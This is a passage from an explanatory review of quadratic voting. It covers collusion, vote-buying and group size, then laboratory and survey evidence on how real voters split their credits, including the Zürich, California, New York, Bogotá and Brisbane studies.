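Part of the problem goes away if credits expire and cannot be transferred. On a ballot with one proposal, like-minded voters already spend all their credits on it, so they gain nothing by averaging their spending. They can still recruit people who don't care about the result, and on a ballot with several proposals they can trade votes across them.

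### Deals in which nobody pays more

In the example with nine friends, each friend spends a credit for someone else's benefit. Georgescu and colleagues think most people would refuse, so they propose a stricter definition of collusion. Under it, the vote total on every proposal must stay the same, no member may spend more credits than before, and at least one must spend fewer.

Opponents can meet this test by cancelling each other's votes. Suppose five people plan to cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on a proposal, for a total of 3 votes at a cost of 157. Georgescu and colleagues give a procedure that changes these to 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1. The total is still 3, but the cost is only 5. (One vote each from the first, third and fifth voters would cost 3 and also leave nobody worse off.)

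Another method works when everyone votes in the same direction. Suppose one voter plans six votes for a park and three for a library, and another plans two and seven. If the first moves a vote from the park to the library and the second does the reverse, the totals remain 8 and 10, but the first voter's cost falls from 45 to 41 and the second's from 53 to 45. Larger groups can do this in a ring, with each member moving a vote from a proposal she supports more to one she supports less. Georgescu and colleagues expect such opportunities in almost every real election, because people's priorities rarely match.

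By definition, these deals don't change the totals. When people pay in money, the only harm is that everyone else gets smaller refunds. With a fixed budget, the members can spend the credits they save on more votes, as Kovalchuk's three voters do. The definition compares each member's cost only with what she would have paid without the deal, so she may still gain by cheating. In the cancelling example, the first voter could promise to cast no votes and then cast all seven.

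### How big a group has to be

Weyl defends quadratic voting by arguing that a group must be large to do much harm, and that large groups are hard to hold together. This part of his study, too, relies on approximations.

The defence is weakest when one side has a clear lead and nobody expects collusion. In the earlier example of a million voters, the supporters led by about ten votes. An opponent with 60 credits at stake would not spend 100 to overturn that lead by herself. But two such opponents can each buy just over five votes for about 25 credits, and both gain more than they spend. Neither has a reason to back out if she trusts the other, because they would lose without her votes.

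Weyl applies the theory to California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage, assuming that a few people place a very high value on the outcome. If nobody expected collusion, three to seven of the most committed people could do serious damage by colluding, which is hardly better than rival mechanisms in which two are enough.

The number rises to nearly 100 if the group must leave no member with a reason to defect. Defection is a bigger obstacle in an evenly balanced electorate. In the earlier example with 10,000 voters, a person with 100 credits at stake buys 0.45 votes when she acts alone. If five such people acted together, each would buy 2.24 votes and expect a net gain of about 5 credits, compared with 1.8 if they acted separately. But a member who secretly bought only 0.45 votes would expect to gain 8.2 credits. A secret ballot prevents the others from catching her. Weyl would also make collusion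 illegal and reward members who report it.

Other voters' reactions are a stronger check. If supporters suspect a conspiracy, they see a greater chance of a close result and buy more votes. If M opponents each have 100 credits at stake, each can buy up to ten votes, so a lead of more than 10M votes deters them. For a group of 100, that is 1,000 votes, which a million voters can supply by buying about a thousandth of a vote each. Weyl estimates that if voters expected a group of the 100 strongest opponents in California, about 0.5% of the possible benefit would be lost, up from 0.058% without collusion. A group would need roughly a thousand members to make a serious difference. But this protection requires voters to know how likely such a group is, and a group that keeps its existence secret faces only the weaker checks.

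### Buying votes from strangers

Bribery can replace trust between members, because a buyer can pay people who don't care about her cause. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues study this in DAOs in *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025). They group voters with similar interests into blocs and measure decentralisation by how evenly tokens are spread across blocs. In the version they use for their proofs, the measure is 2 if the largest bloc holds a quarter of the tokens and 1 if it holds half. One owner's extra accounts don't affect the measure because they are all in the same bloc.

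They prove that bribery makes a DAO less decentralised, because it aligns the interests of the people who take the money. They also prove that the risk of systemic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralised. The second result is in tension with Weyl's argument, which relies on large electorates to make collusion difficult.

One reason for the link may be that each vote is so unlikely to decide a result. Suppose the park, library and shelter are worth $8,000, $4,000 and $1,000 to the resident, and each vote has a one in a million chance of deciding a result. Her 100 expiring credits then give her an expected gain of 9 cents. If she cares only about influencing the results, she would sell her ballot for a dime. Many people would refuse on principle, but a buyer could still buy ballots from those who accept.

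Fábrega and colleagues assume one vote per token, so their theorem gives no group size to compare with Weyl's figure of a thousand. But it does weaken his assumption that large groups are hard to assemble. Marketplaces for DAO votes already exist, and because most DAO ballots are public, a buyer can check that the seller voted as agreed. A secret ballot, which Georgescu and colleagues recommend as the main defence, would prevent buyers from checking this.

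Secrecy does nothing against account splitting, because a person with a hundred accounts casts all the votes herself and doesn't need to check how anyone else voted. Identity checks can stop her from opening the accounts, but they cannot stop real people from selling their votes. A buyer who obtains other people's credentials, not just their promises, gets past both defences.

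## How real voters split their votes

A voter who casts six votes for a park and three for a library may care twice as much about the park, or she may care equally about both but think a vote for the park is twice as likely to matter. Her votes on each proposal are proportional to her valuation of it times its pivotality, the chance she thinks a vote has of changing the outcome. A ballot on ten proposals therefore gives nine ratios of that product, but explaining the ballot requires nine ratios of valuations and nine of pivotalities. Economists call this an identification problem, and collecting more ballots of the same kind doesn't solve it.

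Researchers therefore need another way to learn one of the two quantities. They can set the valuations by paying people if their side wins, or ask people separately how much each proposal matters to them. They could also tell a random half of the voters that the vote on one proposal is close and see whether those voters move votes to it.

### When the experimenter sets the valuations

Goeree and Zhang recruited 250 people at two universities in Zürich and had them choose between two options in groups of three or eleven. In each round, each person learned from a computer which option she favoured and how much was at stake. The stake was 10 points three times out of four and 70 otherwise, and she gained that amount if her option won and lost it if it didn't. In the notation used here, u was therefore 20 or 140 points, or about 1.3 or 9.3 Swiss francs in groups of eleven. She could buy up to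 ten whole votes, and v votes cost either v²/3 or 2v²/3 points.

Every group used both quadratic and majority voting for twenty rounds and then picked one of them for twenty more. The averages below come from the groups that picked quadratic voting, so these voters had already practiced.

| Group size and price | Equilibrium votes, u = 20 and u = 140 | Average votes bought | Equilibrium ratio | Actual ratio |
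|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, 2v²/3 | 1 and 5 | 1.61 and 4.39 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 11 people, 2v²/3 | 1 and 5 | 1.70 and 5.19 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 11 people, v²/3 | 1 and 7 | 2.29 and 5.77 | 7 | 2.5 |

People with little at stake bought too many votes. At the lower price, each vote raised a voter's chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points in equilibrium. That was worth 0.67 points to someone with u = 20, so she did best with one vote and broke even at two. These voters bought 2.29 votes on average, so on average they would have been better off buying none. Other voters made mistakes too, but by a rough calculation, the best response to the votes people actually bought was still about one vote for u = 20 and six for u = 140.

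The Zürich averages don't support Lalley and Weyl's summary of the laboratory evidence, that votes are proportional to valuations with some noise. Valuations differed by a factor of seven, but votes differed by a factor of about three or less, which is closer to the square root of seven (2.65) than to seven. A voter who always spends the same share of her valuation would behave this way, and at the higher price people with low and high valuations did spend about the same share. This gives too much weight to the number of people on each side, as a cubic price would. With the averages at the lower price, three people with 20 points at stake would outvote one person with 140 by 6.9 votes to 5.8. The experiment tested only two valuations, which is enough to reject strict proportionality here but not to establish the shape of the whole curve.

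Lalley and Weyl also cite *Purchasing Votes without Cash* (2014), by Juan Camilo Cárdenas, César Mantilla and Román David Zárate. Goeree and Zhang describe it as a classroom experiment in which students bought votes with raffle tickets for a Colombian football shirt. It produced only two independent observations, too few to test how efficient the rule was or to support the claim of proportionality.

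Goeree and Zhang's own explanation is that voters exaggerate small chances of affecting the result. In the model they fit to all the groups, a voter acts as if her first vote at the lower price raised her chance of winning from 50% to about 62%, when the true increase is to 53%. Seven votes raise her chance to 73%, but she acts as if they raised it to 83%. Because the exaggeration is greatest for the first vote, it leads people with little at stake to buy too many votes. The exaggeration alone would reduce the ratio of votes from 7 to about 3.8. In the model, random error accounts for the remaining difference.

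The decisions were nevertheless better than under majority rule. On a scale where 100% means the side with more at stake always wins and −100% means it always loses, weighted by the amounts involved, quadratic voting scored between 85% and 93%. Majority voting without mistakes would have scored between 71% and 79%. In rounds where the majority had less at stake, quadratic voting scored 43% at the lower price and 55% at the higher one, while majority voting would have scored −100%. If every voter had bought exactly the average number of votes for her valuation, quadratic voting would have scored at least 96%. Most of the loss therefore came from voters deviating from these averages, not from the low ratio between the averages.

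Eighteen of the twenty groups of eleven chose quadratic voting for the later rounds, but only four of the ten groups of three did. In groups of eleven, participants with high valuations, whom the rule is supposed to help, did no better than they would have under majority voting, and they did worse at the higher price.

### One budget, four propositions

Voters with a fixed budget can make a different kind of mistake. In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez surveyed 647 Californians about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's ballot, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. Respondents first said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance. About half then used quadratic voting and the rest used storable votes. To give the choices some consequence, Casella and Sanchez promised $250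 for each proposition that passed to an organisation supporting it.

One simplified version of quadratic voting let respondents choose between four sets of votes. A respondent could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. The squared weights in each set add up to 4, 4.32, 4.5 and 4, so the sets roughly match what a budget of 4 credits could buy, with a slight bonus for choosing two or three votes.

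Of the 313 respondents whose answers Casella and Sanchez kept, 40% chose the single heavy vote. Casella and Sanchez calculated from the points that only 24% should have done so. Fewer than 10% voted on all four propositions.

Even 24% is probably too high, because Casella and Sanchez assigned each person the set of votes closest to her proportional split, which isn't always the set with the largest expected gain. If a vote is equally likely to matter on every proposition, a single vote of weight 2 beats two votes of weight 1.5 only when the favourite is at least three times as important as the runner-up. Someone who gives her propositions 60, 30, 10 and 0 points should therefore cast two votes, which are worth 1.5 × (60 + 30) = 135 to her, against 2 × 60 = 120 for the single vote. The respondents' choices fit a much lower threshold of about 1.3 times. About half of the choices didn't fit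 even the best-fitting thresholds. Once people had picked a set, though, they usually put the votes on the propositions they had called most important.

The Californians concentrated their votes too much, whereas the voters in Zürich distinguished too little between high and low stakes. Both can be true because the tasks differed. In Zürich a voter kept any money she didn't spend, and her mistake was to spend too much of it on rounds that hardly mattered to her. In California nobody could save anything, and the menu offered one vote that was visibly stronger than all the others. Some respondents may also have spread their 100 points more evenly than their preferences justified, since they had no financial reason to be accurate, in which case their votes were less excessive than they look.

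All four results were the same as under majority rule, although the immigration proposition failed by only 124.6 to 124.4 in weighted votes. To see how the rules might perform in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from their respondents. With the respondents' actual quadratic ballots, a minority won at least one proposition in 35% of the samples. Majority rule already achieved 95% of what was possible. Quadratic voting captured 64% of the gains that majority rule missed, but the difference in the average was not statistically significant. In 36% of the cases where a minority won at least one proposition, the electorate as a whole ended up worse off than under majority rule. With theoretically optimal ballots, that figure would have been 14%.

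Giving every voter one regular vote on each proposition as well would partly remedy over-concentration. Harmful results would fall from 36% to 17% of the samples with a minority victory, and the share of missed gains captured would rise from 64% to 81%.

People made mistakes with storable votes too. About 74% gave their bonus vote to the proposition they had rated most important. If everyone had done so, the ballots would have captured 72% of the gains that majority rule missed, but the actual ballots captured 29%. To compare the two rules directly, Casella and Sanchez combined the two samples and simulated both rules with models of how people vote. On average, quadratic voting achieved 97% of the possible gains, storable votes 94% and majority rule 90%. Again, these differences were not statistically significant.

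### Do people look for close races?

The immigration proposition was the closest of the four and attracted 45 of the single heavy votes, more than any other. This suggests that respondents considered how likely their votes were to decide the outcome, but they also gave this proposition the most points, so they may simply have cared about it more. It would be impossible to distinguish these explanations without the points.

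In the storable-vote sample, Casella and Sanchez estimated how often people put the bonus vote on their most important proposition, on the closest one, on a familiar one about education, or on one chosen at random. Importance accounted for 63% of choices and closeness for only 4%, an estimate whose margin of error includes zero. At the end of the survey, they showed respondents the results of an earlier poll and let them change their answers, but very few did. This suggests that people mostly follow their valuations. However, respondents had little reason to believe that one survey answer would decide anything, and there was no comparison group that didn't see the poll.

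Goeree and Zhang conclude that their participants thought mainly about cost and not about their chance of deciding the result, but their experiment doesn't settle this. When the price halved in groups of eleven, people with low valuations increased their votes from 1.70 to 2.29, although the equilibrium is one vote at either price if people can only buy whole votes. That increase, a factor of 1.35, is close to the factor of about 1.4 by which everyone's equilibrium votes would rise if votes were divisible. At the higher price, people bought about the same number of votes in groups of three and eleven, but the equilibrium is also the same in both.

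Even when researchers know voters' valuations, they can't easily tell what voters believe. A voter who exaggerates the small chance of a tie can buy about as many votes as one who ignores that chance and spends a fixed share of her valuation. Asking participants how likely they think a tie is would help distinguish the two.

### Surveys that decide nothing

In most opinion surveys, the chance of casting a deciding vote hardly matters, because no answer changes a policy. This removes one of the two unknowns, but also the incentive on which the theory depends. If respondents still split their credits carefully, it must be because they want to express themselves accurately.

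*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) compared quadratic ballots with a seven-point rating scale running from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". The researchers used surveys designed by Collective Decision Engines, the company that Posner and Weyl founded. Registered US voters gave their views on ten policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and gun background checks. 1,095 people used the rating scale, 1,048 had 100 credits to spend on quadratic votes, and 1,055 did both. The researchers neither assigned how much each policy mattered to voters nor asked them separately, so the actual splits can't be compared with the best ones.

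On the rating scale, 42% of answers were at one of the two extremes. The quadratic answers clustered nearer the middle, which Quarfoot and colleagues describe as moderation. This is partly due to the limit on credits. Three votes on every policy cost 90 credits and four would cost 160, so nobody could take a very strong position on everything. But few people spread their credits that evenly. On average, people cast three or more votes on about four of the ten policies, and only 1.4% of those who completed both surveys did so on all ten.

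People revised their quadratic answers about five times on average and their ratings once. Quarfoot and colleagues take this as a sign of greater thought, but they counted revisions differently for the two methods. On the quadratic ballot, adding another vote to the same policy after a two-second pause counted as a revision. About 3.5 of the five revisions increased a vote, which could just mean people were adding votes one at a time.

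To check whether strong answers meant anything, the survey asked respondents which issues they wanted more information about in order to take action. The rating scale and quadratic voting gave almost identical results when Quarfoot and colleagues grouped the answers into strong and moderate. Among people strongly in favour of a policy, 42.3% asked for information after using the rating scale and 42.8% after quadratic voting. The quadratic ballot had an advantage only within the strong group, where people who had cast four or more votes were more likely to ask than people who had cast three, while the rating scale put all of them in the same category. Respondents liked the quadratic survey slightly less, giving it 7.9 out of 10, against 8.5 for the rating scale.

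Donations are a tougher comparison because they cost the respondent money. Cheng, Li and colleagues tested quadratic surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in *I Can Show What I Really Like* (2021). According to the research group's summary, *In a nutshell* (Crowd Dynamics Lab, 2022), participants answered either a quadratic survey or a rating-scale survey about which social causes the government should support. They then had a chance to win $35 and decided how much of it they would give to a charity for each cause. Quadratic answers matched the donations significantly better than ratings did. A similar experiment about the quality of online videos gave the same result.

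Medium and large budgets worked better than small ones. Rounding may be part of the reason, since it matters more with a small budget. In a third experiment, a budget with a flat price per vote did no better than the rating scale, and neither did squared prices without a budget. Crowd Dynamics Lab calls these results preliminary, but they fit the theory, in which the best split depends on both the squared price and the budget.

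The donations measure valuations imperfectly. A person may care more about cancer than about homelessness and still give to a shelter because she thinks $10 will achieve more there. Her donation reflects both how much she cares and how much difference she expects to make, which is another form of the identification problem.

A survey in Bogotá is harder to reconcile with self-interested voting. *Making the Public Work* describes the survey, which asked people living at different distances from a planned subway about spending priorities, with some of them using quadratic voting. If votes followed personal stakes, people who expected to use the line should have cast more votes for it. In an earlier paper on the survey, *Distributive Impacts and Support for Mass Transportation Projects*, Holland (2018) found that neither living near the line nor using public transport predicted support. Respondents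 may have been thinking about the city as a whole, or they may have had private reasons that distance doesn't capture, such as fear of construction noise or higher rents, and their votes alone can't show which.

### Leftover credits and long ballots

In the survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, unexpectedly few people cast exactly zero votes on a policy. The researchers suspect that respondents with a few credits left over bought single votes on issues about which they were neutral. This is plausible because one spare credit buys a first vote on a new issue, while adding a fourth vote on an existing one takes seven credits. Rounding alone should not produce such a gap, because if people round their ideal split to the nearest whole vote, zero covers as wide a range of valuations as any other number. But the survey can't rule out that few people really are neutral about issues like abortion or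 gun control. The researchers suggest letting people buy fractions of a vote or save unused credits, and either change would help test whether leftover credits explain the gap.

Some voters leave credits unspent. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City*, an organiser's account of a participatory budgeting vote, in which residents help decide how to spend public money, reports that around 18% of participants did not use all their credits. The organisers had provided written instructions, a video, a display of the remaining credits and a reminder on submission. RadicalxChange thinks the unspent credits suggest that some voters may not have understood the system. It may be right, but because voters can cast only whole votes, even a perfectly planned ballot can leave a few credits over, and the 18% includes everyone with unspent credits, whether they had 2 left or 60. In the same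 pilot, 80% of voters were satisfied with the process.

The mental effort grows with the length of the ballot. Taiwan's 2019 Presidential Hackathon asked people to use quadratic voting on 136 proposals. While comparing that many options, voters have to remember that removing a vote from one may not free the number of credits needed to add a vote to another. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tried to make this easier in *Organize, Then Vote* (2025). They gave 41 people a quadratic survey about which social issues needed more support, with either 6 or 24 options. Some used an ordinary list, while others sorted the options into positive, neutral and negative groups before assigning votes.

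People who sorted the options first spent more time on each one and moved around the list less, especially when it was long, but changed their votes about as often as people who did not sort first. In interviews, they described thinking more about the wider effects of their choices. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as deeper engagement, though extra time can also mean a task is more laborious. With about ten people in each of the four groups, the study can detect only large differences. It measured effort and behaviour, but not whether the final splits were closer to people's valuations, which is what matters for the theory.

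Wellings and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, tested ways of showing voters how many tokens they had left. Their experiment used cumulative voting, and they argue that the findings also apply to quadratic voting with some extra explanation. That is doubtful for the hardest part of the task, swapping votes between proposals, because in cumulative voting every vote uses the same number of tokens and a voter can swap them without doing any sums.

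### What governments' own votes can tell us

The identification problem fully applies to field data from legislatures. To interpret the 60 votes for Colorado's equal pay bill, a researcher would need a separate record of how much each member valued each bill.

*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, by Bassetti, Chen and Dias, examines whether quadratic surveys affect what politicians do. The researchers gave city councillors in Brisbane reports of residents' opinions on ten policy issues, based on either quadratic votes or a rating scale. They expected councillors who saw how strongly residents felt to follow public opinion more closely, but found no detectable difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, councillors' support for a policy rose by 0.74 for each unit of residents' support with quadratic reports and by 0.71 with ratings.

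The pilot was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its checks on the random assignment cover only 25 councillors, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the pilot randomized the survey type by resident or by suburb. Bassetti and colleagues also point out that councillors may distrust surveys or vote as their party leaders tell them to. In either case, more accurate information about what residents want would not change how the council votes.
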